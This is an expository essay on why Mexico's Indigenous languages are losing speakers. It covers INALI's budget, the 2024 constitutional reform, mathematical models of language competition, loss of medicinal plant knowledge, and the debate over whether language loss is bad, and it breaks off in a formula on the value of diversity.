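A large increase in INALI's funding looks unlikely. INALI belongs to the culture sector, for which the government proposed 15,858.7 million pesos for 2027, a rise of about 1.1% after inflation, according to El Economista's *PPEF 2027* (2026). INALI's 2024 spending equals less than 0.4% of that amount. When the audit ended, INALI was still a separate public body. At that time it was planning a new programme for 2025–2030, in which it intended to rethink its target for other institutions.

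### The 2024 reform and the new research network

In September 2024 Congress amended Article 2 of the Constitution again. The new text makes Indigenous peoples and communities subjects of public law, with legal personality and their own assets. In principle, a community can therefore receive and manage public money instead of waiting for a town council to spend it for them. The text also provides for a multilingual policy that would let people use Indigenous languages in public places.

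The National Institute of Indigenous Peoples (INPI, 2024) presented translations of the reform that December. Working with 168 translators, it had produced versions in 64 variants of 57 languages. These translations cover more than four fifths of the language groupings but less than a fifth of the variants, so many people whose language is on the list would still have to read the text in an unfamiliar variant or in Spanish.

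Constitutional rights of this kind usually need a further law to spell out who must do what. In June 2026 that law was still a proposal. On 29 June the government published the rules for consulting Indigenous and Afro-Mexican peoples about it (SCJN, 2026, the Supreme Court's digest of the official gazette), and it scheduled regional assemblies from 1 July to 13 September (Ibero, *Consulta Ley General Derechos Pueblos Indígenas y Afromexicanos*, 2026).

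In February 2026 the science ministry, Secihti, launched a National Research Network on Indigenous Languages (Renili) to organise research on why languages are losing speakers. The network is open to university linguists, community researchers, language teachers and software developers. The ministry lists four planned actions: an archive of research and teaching materials, a collection of texts or recordings for language technology, a national observatory of languages at risk, and work on strategies to help parents pass their languages on to their children (Secihti, 2026). More than 200 people took part in the launch, and the ministry planned a first national meeting for May.

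The network could fill the gap the auditors found. INALI has mostly counted its own activities, and Renili's observatory could track what happens to the languages. But a launch is only a start, and Mexico has been slow with this kind of work before. The 2003 law required the first national survey of language use within two years, but the catalogue alone took nearly five.

### The speaker share before and after 2003

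The share of Mexicans aged five and over who speak an Indigenous language fell from 16.0% in 1930 to about 7.5% in 1990, or roughly 1.4 percentage points a decade. It fell by about 0.4 points over the next decade, to about 7.1% in the 2000 census, the last before the 2003 law. By 2015 it had fallen by about another 0.5 points, to 6.6%.

The decline has slowed but not stopped, which is little evidence for or against the law. Most of the slowdown came before 2003, and birth rates, migration or how people answered the question could easily explain the small difference since then.

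The timing also weakens the comparison. People mostly learn a first language as small children, so if the law changed what parents did, the effect would appear first among the youngest. In 2015, everyone over twelve had been born before the law took effect. The 2015 figure therefore mostly reflects choices parents made in the twentieth century, and it would have been nearly the same even if every family had started speaking its own language to its newborns in 2003.

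Children born since the law passed are better evidence of its effect. Few of those aged 5 to 14 in INEGI's 2023 survey speak an indigenous language, so recognition has clearly not stopped the shift to Spanish. It may have slowed the shift, but nobody knows how many of these children would have learned the language without the law. Congress passed it for the whole country at once, which left no similar group of Mexicans to compare them with.

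The law may not have been carried out fully enough to judge whether it works. A child whose teacher speaks no Maya has not received the bilingual schooling that the law guarantees, so her failure to learn Maya is little evidence of whether such schooling would work. The low number of interpreters and INALI's tiny budget suggest that many people have never received what the law promises them. Some of the law's benefits also wouldn't show up in the share of people who speak an indigenous language. For example, a defendant benefits from being able to follow her own trial even if her grandchildren speak only Spanish.

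Still, even if officials carried out the law in full, it would probably have only modest effects on transmission, because equal legal validity does little to change the advantage that parents like Mateo expect from Spanish. The right to deal with a government office in Mixtec would help his daughter a few times a year at most, and she could do the same business in Spanish.

Where children still learn the language, people need it every day. According to a speech in the gazette of the Cámara de Diputados (2026), the lower house of Congress, oral tradition and daily activities keep Nahuatl alive in highland towns of Veracruz such as Zongolica and Tehuipango, despite pressure towards a uniform culture. The law can protect people there from officials who insist on Spanish, but it cannot create the everyday use that sustains the language.

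A better test would compare loss rates for children born before and after a particular service reached their town. Researchers could compare towns where the school gained teachers who spoke the local language with similar towns where it did not. They would have to account for bilingual teachers being easier to find where the language is already strong, which would make the schools look more effective than they are. Renili's observatory could make such a study possible if it records children's birth years, the variant their parents speak and the language their teachers actually use in class.

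## When does a small language survive beside a dominant one?

In the best-known mathematical model of language competition, one of the two languages eventually loses all its speakers. Yet many small languages have lasted for centuries beside large ones, and researchers have spent two decades working out what the model leaves out. Their later models allow two languages to coexist, but mostly under conditions that few of Mexico's Indigenous languages meet today.

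### Why one language wins in the simplest model

Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, imagine a population in which everyone speaks either language X or language Y. Nobody speaks both, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. People switch more readily to a language that has more speakers and higher status. If x is the share of people who speak X, and s is the status of X (so that Y has status 1 − s), the share changes at the rate

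dx/dt = c[(1 − x)·x^a·s − x·(1 − x)^a·(1 − s)]

The first half counts people who join X. A share 1 − x of the population could join, and each person in it joins at the rate c·x^a·s. The second half does the same for people who leave X for Y. The constant c sets the speed of the process and doesn't affect which language wins. The exponent a measures how sensitive people are to the number of speakers. If a is 1, a language with twice as many speakers is twice as attractive, and if a is above 1, it is more than twice as attractive.

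Suppose X is Mixtec, with a status of 0.4 against 0.6 for Spanish, in an invented town of 1,000 people where a is 1.31. When 500 people speak Mixtec, about 121 leave it per unit of time and only 81 join. The two groups are the same size, so the difference comes from the higher status of Spanish. When 900 people speak Mixtec, about 35 join and 26 leave. Spanish still has the higher status, but so few people speak it that hardly anyone switches to it.

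At some share between these two, equal numbers join and leave. To find it, take the common factor x(1 − x) out of the equation:

dx/dt = c·x(1 − x)·[s·x^(a − 1) − (1 − s)·(1 − x)^(a − 1)]

The share stops changing if x is 0, if x is 1, or if the two terms in the square brackets are equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives ((1 − x)/x)^(a − 1) = s/(1 − s). Solving that for x gives the tipping point, T:

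T = 1 / (1 + (s/(1 − s))^(1/(a − 1)))

For Mixtec in this town, s/(1 − s) is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and 1/(a − 1) is 1/0.31, or about 3.23. Raising the first number to the power of the second gives about 0.27, so T is 1/1.27, or about 0.79. Mixtec survives only if more than about 79% of the town speaks it at the start.

T is an unstable equilibrium, meaning that a town exactly at T would stay there but the slightest disturbance would move it away. When a is above 1, the first term in the brackets grows as x rises and the second shrinks. If one more family speaks Mixtec, the first term exceeds the second, which brings in more speakers and widens the gap. If one fewer family speaks it, the reverse happens until nobody does. The only stable outcomes are therefore a town where everyone speaks Mixtec and a town where nobody does.

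All this holds only if a is above 1. If a is exactly 1, the brackets contain only 2s − 1, and the language with the higher status displaces the other from any starting point. If a is below 1, a small group is more attractive than its size would suggest, and both languages last. For example, if Mixtec had a status of 0.4 and a were 0.5, the share of the town speaking Mixtec would settle at about 31%.

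### What the data said about the tipping point

Abrams and Strogatz fitted their model to data from 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. For each region they chose the values of c, s, a and the starting share that best fit the recorded numbers of speakers. To their surprise, a was roughly the same across cultures, with a mean of 1.31 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Status varied more. Minett and Wang (2007), in *Modelling endangered languages*, give fitted values of 0.33 for Scottish Gaelic and 0.4 for Welsh, both measured against English.

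Where they could, Abrams and Strogatz used several censuses taken over a long period. Elsewhere they used a single recent census and inferred past language use from the older age groups. For Quechua, they reconstructed an approximate history from the share of Catholic masses that Peruvian priests offered in the language. Many people in Huánuco, in central Peru, still spoke Quechua, but its status in the model was low enough to produce a rapid shift to Spanish. The paper mentions children there who cannot talk with their grandparents, just as Lucía's children would be unable to talk with Juana.

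The spread in a matters more than it seems to. This table gives the starting share of speakers a language needs to survive, for the average a and for values one standard deviation above and below it.

| Status of the language | a = 1.06 | a = 1.31 | a = 1.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | over 99.9% | 91% | 78% |
| 0.40 | 99.9% | 79% | 67% |
| 0.45 | 97% | 66% | 59% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When *a* is close to 1, status nearly always determines which language survives, and even a language that almost everyone speaks will lose if its status is slightly lower. When *a* is larger, a big majority protects a language much better. So the 79% in the example is only an illustration, not a target for a real town.

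The formula also gives the status a language would need to stop losing speakers at a given share of the population. In Yucatán, 23.7% of people spoke Maya in 2020. With a = 1.31, a language with that share needs a status of about 0.59. Parents would have to expect more from Maya than from Spanish, which is far from the case today.

Abrams and Strogatz acknowledged that bilingual societies exist, but argued that in most of them the two groups had lived apart until recently, so competition had only just begun. Their explanation fits much of the history of Nahuatl, whose speakers lived mostly among themselves in colonial villages. It fits the Malinche towns less well, because men there worked in Spanish all day and still spoke Mexicano at home.

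They also proposed a remedy, which is for the government to raise a language's status whenever it loses ground, as they thought Quebec had done for French through laws, schooling and advertising. With this response added, the model gains a stable state in which both languages last. The intervention has to be permanent, because the stability comes entirely from the government's readiness to respond.

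### Bilinguals and similar languages

In 2005 Jorge Mira and Ángel Paredes added bilingual speakers to the model to explain the history of Galician, a close relative of Spanish in north-western Spain. In *Importance of interlinguistic similarity and stable bilingualism when two languages compete*, Mira, Seoane and Nieto (2010) then worked out the long-run outcome for a population with bilingual speakers.

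The model now has three groups: people who speak only X (a share x), people who speak only Y (a share y), and bilinguals. It also has a new number, k, between 0 and 1. When someone who speaks only X gives way to someone who speaks Y, usually because a child has replaced an older person, k is the chance that the newcomer speaks X as well. Mira and Paredes call k the similarity of the two languages, since it is easier to keep both if they are alike. The share who speak only X changes at the rate

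dx/dt = c·s·(1 − k)·(1 − x)·(1 − y)^a − c·(1 − s)·x·(1 − x)^a

and y follows the same equation with the two languages swapped. The attraction of X now depends on 1 − y, which is everyone who speaks X, bilinguals included. Bilinguals therefore add to the attraction of both languages, and a small language can keep its attraction even when hardly anyone speaks only that.

Mira and colleagues simulated 10,000 random starting populations for each combination of s and k they tried. For some combinations, every population ended up with a lasting bilingual group, so they concluded that coexistence was sometimes the only possible outcome. In *An analytic solution of a model of language competition with bilingualism* (2013), Otero-Espinar, Seoane and colleagues solved the equations exactly and corrected this conclusion. When a is above 1, a population that speaks only X or only Y is always stable.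 The simulations had missed some of these outcomes because very few starting populations lead to them. Some values of s and k also allow a third stable state, in which people who speak only X, people who speak only Y and bilinguals coexist.

Coexistence in this model can therefore last without intervention, but only if the population starts in the right range and the languages are similar enough. When a = 1.31, the exact solution requires the similarity k to be at least about 0.38, and at that minimum, languages can coexist only if they have equal status. The more unequal their status, the more similar they have to be.

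For Galician, Mira and colleagues estimated a status of 0.26 and a similarity to Spanish of 0.80. With these values, Galician dies out very slowly. They expected that at the end of this century about half the population would be bilingual and half would speak only Spanish. They expected some bilinguals to remain beyond the end of the next century.

That forecast is very sensitive to the estimate of status, which no one can measure directly. At 0.26, the exact solution has no stable mixed state, but one appears at about 0.29, so an error of 0.03 would be enough to change the outcome from eventual extinction to survival. At 0.30, about three fifths of people in that state would speak only Spanish, nearly all the rest would be bilingual, and fewer than 3% would speak only Galician. The status would have to stay at its new level, but nobody would need to keep adjusting it.

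This route may still be partly open to Mixtec, even though it is unrelated to Spanish, because researchers infer k from the numbers of speakers, not from grammar or vocabulary. For Galician, the inferred k roughly agrees with comparisons of vocabulary. But a community whose families routinely raised children in both languages would also show a high k, however different the languages were. If Mateo had spoken Mixtec to Lucía at home, he would have raised k a little.

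Minett and Wang doubt that the model applies widely. Competing languages often have little in common, and the model lets people go straight from speaking only one language to speaking only the other, which hardly ever happens. They also expect bilinguals to give up the small language once they no longer need it to talk to anyone. That seems too strong, since people also keep a language because it belongs to their family or town.

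### Bilingual families and the timing of help

In Minett and Wang's own model, every shift passes through bilingualism. Children of parents who speak one language learn that language. Children of bilingual parents may learn either or both, and adults who speak one language may learn the other. If z is the share of bilinguals and m is the rate at which children replace adults, the share who speak only X changes at the rate

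dx/dt = m·c₁·s·z·x^a − (1 − m)·c₂·(1 − s)·x·y^a

The first half describes bilinguals' children who learn only X, and the second half describes adult speakers of X who learn Y. The constants c₁ and c₂ set how fast each change happens.

Without intervention, one language still dies. A population in which everyone is bilingual could in principle stay that way, but it is unstable. Once a few people speak only Spanish, some bilingual parents raise their children in Spanish alone, which makes Spanish more attractive to the next parents. Real families do something similar when everyone switches to Spanish because one daughter-in-law doesn't speak the other language.

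Minett and Wang then let the community intervene. In one example, the status of X rises from 0.4 to 0.6 whenever fewer than 30% of people speak only X. This creates a stable mixture. In one run with a simulated population of 1,000, the share who spoke only X settled at about 30%, with another 25% bilingual. The share stayed near 30% because the intervention started whenever it fell below that level and stopped whenever it rose above. If the community ended the intervention permanently, the decline would resume. In a second run from the same starting point, the language died out anyway, because chance has a large effect in small populations.

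They also tested when to intervene, in a population where 80% spoke only X at the start and X had a status of 0.2. If the community could raise that status only to 0.3, success was certain when it acted while X's share was between 50% and 60%, and impossible when it waited until the share was 30% or lower. If it could raise the status to 0.4, success was certain between 40% and 60% and still possible a little above 20%. Stronger help can therefore come later, but it also fails after a certain point.

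Intervention was less reliable when social networks limited who had contact with whom. When everyone in the simulation had contact with everyone else, intervention almost always worked over a wide range of starting shares. When people dealt only with a limited circle, and a few had far more contacts than the rest, the success rate never quite reached 90% and fell to about half for some starting shares. Minett and Wang suggest that the language declines faster once these well-connected people give it up. Without intervention, the network's structure made no noticeable difference.

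Minett and Wang recommend keeping the two languages apart by teaching children in only one of them, which is hard to accept for Mexico. A child who learned only Mixtec would be cut off from most hospitals, courts and jobs. The recommendation also depends on their model's assumption that only people who speak a single language make it attractive, an assumption Mira and Paredes reject. Minett and Wang had not yet fitted their model to any data, so there is little reason to prefer their assumption.

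### Larger families, separate places and separate domains

The number of Indigenous-language speakers in Mexico roughly tripled between 1930 and 2025, while their share of the population fell. None of the models so far can describe this, because they all assume the population stays the same size or every group grows equally fast.

*Demography and Language Competition* (Kandler, 2009) reviews models that include births and movement. In one of them, by Juan Pablo Pinasco and Liliana Romanelli, each language group grows towards its own maximum size. The two languages can then coexist without intervention, because births make up for the people who switch. Anne Kandler and James Steele objected that people in one place share the same resources whatever language they speak. When they gave both groups a common limit, the language with the lower status died out again.

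Large families cannot easily make up for failed transmission. Without other learners, a language keeps its numbers if each woman who speaks it has, on average, about 2.1 children who learn it. At Mexico's national loss rate of 40%, women who speak an Indigenous language would need about 3.5 children each. At the 65% rate for Maya, they would need six.

A small language has a better chance of surviving if it has a region that favours it. Marco Patriarca and Teemu Leppänen divided their imaginary territory into two zones, each favouring a different language, and both languages survived, each in its own zone. Kandler reports a similar result from her work with Steele, and gives the Basque Country as an example of a region whose laws and institutions favour the local language. The coexistence is stable as long as the zones stay different. Highland towns in Veracruz where people need Nahuatl every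 day could also form such a zone, though it shrinks if young people have to leave to find work.

Kandler found that in a territory with no such zones, one language always disappears, even with bilinguals in the model. The higher-status language can be the one that disappears if its speakers arrive in small numbers and scatter too widely among people who speak the other. Bilingualism can delay the loss considerably, because a family needs at least two generations to change its language.

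Kandler also modelled a school programme that teaches the small language to a fixed share of the children who don't speak it. A bilingual group then survives, although nobody speaks only the small language any more. She points out that the group's survival depends entirely on the education policy, and that pupils will lose much of what they learned if they can't use it after leaving school.

Her 2009 model assumes that people use both languages equally in every setting. It therefore leaves out diglossia, in which a community uses each language in different domains, such as one for home and worship and the other for work. In 2010 Kandler, Roman Unger and Steele included diglossia in a model of Britain's Celtic languages, representing it as a steady demand for the small language in a restricted domain.

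Steady demand for a language in one domain changes the result because it doesn't fade as speakers become rare. Suppose that each year 1% of non-speakers learn the language for that domain, while the language loses 4% of its speakers. The gains and losses balance when 20% of people speak it. If the share falls to 10%, more people join than leave, so it recovers. This works without a government running it, but only while the domain lasts. Written Nahuatl had such a domain in the town councils and courts of New Spain, and lost it after independence.

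### Learning thresholds

In the original model, each additional speaker makes a language more attractive. But people can't pick up a language they rarely hear, and once they hear it often enough, hearing it more may not matter much. *Learning thresholds lead to stable language coexistence* (Tamm, Heinsalu and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each language a threshold. Below it nobody learns the language, and above it people switch to the language at a constant rate.

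When both languages are above their thresholds, the equation becomes very simple. With time measured in units of about fifty years,

dx/dt = s(1 − x) − (1 − s)x = s − x

The language's share of the population moves towards its status, s, because more people leave the language than join it when the share is above s, and more join than leave when it is below. If the language had a status of 0.3 and both languages had a threshold of 20%, it would settle at 30% of the population from any starting share between 20% and 80%. This coexistence is stable and needs no intervention.

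With thresholds of 35%, the same language would die out unless it started above 65%, because it would fall below its threshold on the way down to 30%. With thresholds of 70%, a population in the middle range would hardly change, since neither group would meet the other often enough to learn its language. Tamm and colleagues think something like this has happened in Estonia, Quebec and Canada as a whole, where the balance between languages is changing so slowly that migration or birth rates might explain all of the change.

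The thresholds fix a weakness in the original model. When a is 1 or more, that model predicts that a shrinking language will lose a larger percentage of its remaining speakers every year, because each loss makes it less attractive. But the decline of Welsh in Wales and Swedish in Finland has slowed in recent decades. For Welsh censuses from 1891 to 2021, the threshold model's average squared error was less than a third of the original model's, and its curve levels off at about 13% of the population. The fit was even better for Swedish since 1950, where the curve levels off at 5%.

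Tamm and colleagues used census data on the first language of people of different ages, and found that the share whose first language was Quechua fell from about 25% to 6% over some seventy years, and that the decline sped up. Both models fit this well. In the original model, the rate at which Quechua speakers switched to Spanish rose only a little, while the much smaller movement from Spanish to Quechua almost stopped.

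The threshold model's stable state requires as many people to take up the small language as give it up, so a fair number of Spanish speakers would have to learn Mixtec. Few do in Mexico, where nearly all children of Spanish-speaking mothers grow up without an Indigenous language. A language can be well above its threshold in a village and still lose speakers every year if nobody takes it up.

### How much the fitted curves prove

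A smooth curve with three or four adjustable numbers will fit most sets of census figures that fall steadily, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model describes what people are doing. Isern and Fort (2014), in *Language extinction and linguistic fronts*, fitted a different equation to the 2003 paper's Gaelic, Welsh and Quechua data and got an equal or better fit. Tamm and colleagues found that the original model could match their result for Welsh if a were about 0.09, far below the usual range. For Quechua, the best fit came from a pair of exponential curves for which they could suggest no mechanism.

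The decline of Welsh may instead have slowed because Wales has greatly expanded teaching in Welsh since the mid-twentieth century. Census totals can't distinguish this explanation from a learning threshold, though the two have very different implications for a language without such schools. The Swedish result depends on where the data begin. Tamm and colleagues started in 1950 because the pattern changed around the Second World War, but over the whole period from 1880, a plain exponential decline fits about as well as the original model.

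*Bayesian parametric estimation shows the effects of social prestige and bilingualism* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimated a range of plausible values for each parameter, whereas earlier studies mostly reported a single best value. It covered six pairs of languages in Europe and North America, and tested whether the data supported any difference in status within each pair. The data favoured unequal status by more than 1,000 to 1 for Spanish and English in the United States, but by less than 3 to 1 for Welsh and Gaelic against English, which statisticians usually consider very weak evidence. Hardly anyone doubts that English had the higher status in Wales and Scotland, so the weak result mainly shows how little can be inferred from a handful of censuses.

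In five of the six cases, Yang and colleagues found that bilinguals slowed the direct shift from the smaller language to the larger. For French speakers in Canada, the estimated rate of shift to English was 0.23 with bilinguals in the model and 1.16 without them. This agrees with Kandler's theoretical finding. But some of the difference may come from the method, since a model without bilinguals counts every change as a direct switch.

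In the paper's estimates for the United States, English speakers become Spanish-only speakers faster than Spanish speakers become English-only. The paper suggests that policies encouraging people to learn Spanish may be responsible. Immigration from Spanish-speaking countries seems a much more likely reason, since a model that only counts switching between groups would count new arrivals as people who had switched.

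Even a model that fitted the data perfectly would not explain why people choose the language they do. *A behavioural model of minority language shift* (2021) criticises the whole family of models on these grounds, because none of them represents people making decisions. Tamm and colleagues note that researchers have applied similar equations to religious affiliation and political polarisation, and others have applied them to AI-assisted writing. A curve that fitted the spread of an AI assistant's phrases or opinions would not show that people adopt them for the reasons that led Mateo to speak Spanish to his daughter.

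### What thousands of languages have in common

The worldwide study by Bromham and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it compares thousands of languages at one moment instead of following any of them over time. It uses 51 possible predictors, including number of speakers, legal recognition, education policy, roads and the natural environment. A pattern across so many languages is harder to produce by adjusting a curve to fit the data.

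Some of its results agree with the models. Speaker numbers matter, as expected if people are drawn to languages that others speak, and the link with denser roads fits the finding that a small language lasts longer where it has its own territory. The link with schooling could have several causes. School might raise the status of the dominant language, take away a setting where the small one was used, or give children enough exposure to learn the dominant language well. These are separate mechanisms in the models, but the study's figures can't distinguish between them.

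Bromham and colleagues also found that languages with many neighbours are in less danger, which is harder to reconcile with the 2003 model. Abrams and Strogatz thought that languages had survived together mainly because their speakers rarely met, which implies that more contact should put a language in more danger. Perhaps neighbouring languages of similar size and status put little pressure on one another, or people who grow up among several languages are used to keeping more than one. The number of neighbours seems to matter much less than whether one of them gives access to schooling and jobs that the others can't.

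Yang and colleagues say the study's projected tripling would bring the rate of loss to at least one language a month. At twelve a year, fewer than 900 languages would be lost between now and 2100, well short of the study's total for the century, so the rate would have to keep rising after the first 40 years. That is plausible because in many communities today's adults speak the language but their children do not, so the last speakers will die several decades from now.

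## What else disappears when a language does?

Some of what a community knows and does depends on its language, but much does not. Ritual speech and many plant names are usually lost when a community shifts to Spanish or English, while town assemblies, communal work and a sense of belonging to a people often survive. Language loss can only be a model for the loss of normative diversity if norms tend to disappear along with languages, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that knowledge does.

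### Knowledge of plants

In 2021 Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte tried to measure how much medicinal knowledge exists in only one language. They analysed records of 3,597 medicinal plant species and 12,495 uses, linked to 236 Indigenous languages in North America, north-western Amazonia and New Guinea. More than 75% of the uses were each recorded in only one language, according to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*. Threatened languages accounted for over 86% of these unique uses in North America and Amazonia, and for 31% in New Guinea. Fewer than 5% of the plant species were under threat, so a remedy is more likely to disappear because people forget it than because the plant dies out.

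A "use" means a plant paired with one of 20 broad medical categories, such as digestive or dental health, as Pesquisa FAPESP's *A neglected threat to ethnobotany* explains. If one people boils a bark for stomach ache and another for constipation, they count as sharing the use, which makes the 75% a conservative estimate. But patchy records push the figure up, because a remedy that ten peoples know will look unique if botanists have asked only one of them. Coverage is uneven even in a larger follow-up on the Amazon basin, *The forest of knowledge under global change* (Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte, 2026), which compiles 90,536 reports from 700 publications. Five peoples account for 47% of the reports, and half of Amazonia's Indigenous groups do not appear at all.

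The follow-up estimates that Amazonia would lose 26% of its plant knowledge if its threatened languages disappeared, or 61% if the many reports with no language recorded also came from threatened languages. Both figures assume that everything speakers knew is lost with their language. Cámara-Leret and colleagues call this a worst case. The assumption needs testing, because a healer who has switched to Spanish can still tell her daughter which bark to boil.

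Kik, Adamec and colleagues (2021), in *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea*, tested the link in individuals. They asked 6,190 secondary-school students to name 24 body parts in their Indigenous language, then tested them on local birds and traditional uses of plants. Students who spoke their language better knew more about both, even after the researchers allowed for family background and town life. Students who could not name a plant in their own language could answer in English or in Tok Pisin, the country's lingua franca. Those answers covered a narrower range of uses, and ten species dominated the remedies. Only two of the ten were native, and the rest included papaya and aloe vera.

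Part of this link comes from the test, because a student who cannot name a bird scores badly however much she knows about its habits. Town life may also weaken both kinds of knowledge, since teenagers at boarding school spend less time in the forest and with their grandparents. The model can adjust only for differences that the questionnaire measured.

In some places, the knowledge disappears before the language does. *Nine Centuries, Seven Words* (2026) describes villages in southern Italy where people stopped gathering wild plants, then forgot how to prepare them, and kept the old dialect names longest. Hardly anyone under sixty still used those names. The dialect was lost after people there gave up gathering, so its loss cannot have caused them to stop.

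Wilmar D'Angelis, a Brazilian linguist interviewed by Pesquisa FAPESP, says some Indigenous peoples who gave up their language kept much of their ancestral knowledge because they continued their practices. He also thinks names help people learn. In Tupi, *mangará* refers to plants with edible tubers, and ginger is *mangarataia*, "mangará that burns". Someone who learns the Spanish or Portuguese word for ginger has to find out separately that it burns.

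### Does language shape thought?

A bolder claim is that every language gives its speakers their own view of the world, which dies with it. Linguists associate this idea with Benjamin Lee Whorf, who wrote in the 1930s. In *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* (2026), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and an outsider to the field, notes that Whorf's claims about Native American languages and time were discredited long ago, but accepts that later experiments have established smaller effects of language on thought.

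Russian, for example, has separate words for light blue and dark blue and no single word for both. In one experiment, people saw a blue square and had to say which of two others matched it. Russian speakers answered 124 milliseconds faster on average when Russian had a different word for the wrong square's color, while English speakers showed no such difference. The Russian speakers lost this advantage when they had to silently rehearse a string of digits, which suggests that they had been using the words to help compare the squares.

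Researchers found a larger effect in Mexico. Speakers of Tseltal in Tenejapa, in the highlands of Chiapas, often say "uphill" or "downhill" where a Spanish speaker would say "left" or "right". In the 1990s Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson showed people a row of objects, then had them turn round to another table and make the same row again. Dutch speakers mostly kept the order from left to right, while Tseltal speakers mostly kept the order from uphill to downhill. But the task was ambiguous, because either row could count as "the same". When Peggy Li and colleagues (2011) gave people in Tenejapa tasks with only one right answer, they could reason well from left and right. Their language was associated with a habit that they could set aside when a task required it.

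Moral judgements can vary with language too. Albert Costa and colleagues (2014) asked people whether they would push one man off a footbridge to save five others from a runaway tram. About 20% said yes when asked in their native language, and about 33% when asked in a foreign one. The effect seems to come from using a foreign language, whichever it is, perhaps because people feel less emotion in it. So it might affect Mateo, who learned Spanish at school, but not his daughter, who grew up with it.

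These effects are real, but they are much too small or too easily overridden to preserve a whole morality. Davis's most interesting example is an old Hawaiian name for sulphur, *kūkae pele* ("Pele's excrement"), which links it to the volcano goddess and to a family of plant names and stories. A newer word, *sulufura*, comes from English and has none of those associations. Anyone can tell the story of Pele in English, as Davis points out, but the word *sulufura* doesn't bring her to mind, even for people who still speak Hawaiian.

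### Practices that need the language, and practices that don't

Some creations cannot exist in translation. The linguist Ken Hale gave an extreme example in *Endangered Languages* (Hale, Krauss and colleagues, 1992). On Mornington Island in northern Australia, Lardil men learned a ritual vocabulary called Damin during their initiation. It replaced every Lardil word with fewer than 200 of its own, each covering a very wide range of meanings. For instance, it had one pronoun for any group that included the speaker and another for everyone else, where Lardil had 19 pronouns. An initiate could in principle learn Damin in a day and then say almost anything. But Damin used Lardil's grammar, so nobody could form a sentence in it without knowing Lardil.

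But Damin disappeared because a Christian mission banned initiation in the early twentieth century. Younger men then never learned Damin, though people kept speaking ordinary Lardil, and Hale could still study it with them in 1960.

Some social rules are also easier to learn through vocabulary. Lardil has different kinship terms for cousins who are preferred as spouses and cousins who are a second choice. Damin had only five kinship terms but still made that distinction, while English speakers call them all cousins. Nahuatl speakers in the Malinche towns choose among several levels of respect when they address someone, so a child who learns to speak properly also learns whom to defer to. People could follow either set of rules in another language, but somebody would have to teach the rules separately.

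Other practices can survive without the language. In the state of Oaxaca, 417 of the 570 municipalities choose their authorities by customary rules instead of through political parties. Typically, residents meet in an assembly, appoint one another to a series of ranked, unpaid posts, and owe the town days of communal labour called *tequio*. In many of these towns, most people speak an Indigenous language, but in others, including some in the Mixteca region, few still do, and the assembly meets in Spanish. People learn the assembly's rules by taking part, so the practice doesn't depend on which language parents speak at home.

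Identity lasts even longer. Most Mexicans who identify as Indigenous do not speak an Indigenous language, but that does not show how many of them live by different rules from their neighbours.

When most of Ireland became independent in 1922, fewer than one in five people there spoke Irish. By then, Irish people had built a national movement and a distinct literature, both largely in English. In the 2022 census, about 40% said they could speak Irish, but only about 72,000 used it daily outside school. The rural Irish-speaking districts are still shrinking. The Foundation for Endangered Languages reports that new growth comes from cities, where people have deliberately created communities around schools, as in Belfast. But the Irish had advantages that few small peoples have, including their own state and school system.

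A language border can also keep norms apart. In Switzerland, French-speaking and German-speaking villages lie a few kilometres apart under the same national laws. Beatrix Eugster and colleagues (2017) found that unemployed people just on the Romance-language side of the border took about seven weeks longer to find work, which they attributed to different attitudes to work. People talk, marry and follow the news mostly in their own language, so they pick up attitudes mainly from their own side of the border. This is a likelier explanation than grammar, and probably the strongest link between language and norms. When a village shifts to Spanish, its young people become much more exposed to other people's customs, even though its own don't have to change.

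### Is it bad when a language disappears?

Hale accepted that people have always given up languages, but he thought the modern process was different because politically dominant languages and cultures were overwhelming local ones everywhere, as part of a wider loss of diversity. In the same set of essays, Michael Krauss guessed that half of the world's 6,000 or so languages would die out in the coming century, and called television "cultural nerve gas". Hale thought recordings were not enough, since new traditions grow only where people still use a language. Linguists have a small record of Damin, for example, but they will never know how the Lardil would have developed it. Hale also pointed to poets who had begun to write in Navajo, Hualapai and other languages of the American Southwest.

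Peter Ladefoged, a phonetician who had recorded many endangered languages, disagreed. In *Another view of endangered languages*, Ladefoged (1992) wrote that Tanzania was striving for unity, and that it saw tribalism as a threat and the spread of Swahili as a major part of that effort. He thought a visiting linguist would be irresponsible to seem to work against it. He also described a speaker of Dahalo, a dying language of Kenya, whose sons had been to school and spoke only Swahili. The father was proud of them, and Ladefoged asked what right he himself had to say that the man was wrong.

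Nancy Dorian, who had studied the decline of Gaelic in Scottish fishing villages since the 1960s, replied in 1993. She argued that linguists cannot stay out of politics, because even recording a threatened language is a political act. She also thought that parents like the Dahalo father gave up their languages under pressure from people who looked down on them, and that the parents' descendants often regretted the loss once they were secure enough to care.

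The disagreement has lasted, partly along regional lines. In a review of five books on endangered languages, Kruijt and Turin (2017) describe a tradition of scepticism among specialists in Africa. One of them, Gerrit Dimmendaal, calls it "politically condescending" to require revival work as part of recording a language, and sympathises with poor parents who want their children to learn the national language. Salikoko Mufwene complains in *Language Endangerment* that researchers have said very little about what speakers gain and lose, and names Ladefoged as an exception.

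Ladefoged and Dorian could both be right about the same family, since a father can choose sensibly among unfair options. But parents rarely have to pick one language or the other, and each family that switches adds to the pressure on the next. A village can therefore lose a language that most of its families would have liked to keep. That is a good reason to offer parents better schools and public services in their own language, but it doesn't entitle an outsider to tell them what to speak at home.

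### The value of diversity and the value of convergence

A variety of cultures is partly a store of things that people have already tried. Davis cites vinblastine, a drug for Hodgkin's disease. In the 1950s, researchers at Eli Lilly were studying the rosy periwinkle because healers used it for diabetes, and they found a cancer drug instead. Customs may be similarly useful, since a society in trouble can look at how others share water or care for old people. But a custom can also last for centuries because it suits whoever is in charge, so its age alone is weak evidence that it works well.

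Diversity also protects against everyone making the same mistake. Suppose that *n* communities each estimate something, such as how much fish a lake can supply, and then average their answers. Their errors average out to zero in the long run, each has the same variance *v*, and the correlation between any two communities' errors is *r*. The variance of the error in the average is then

v·[r + (1 − r)/n]

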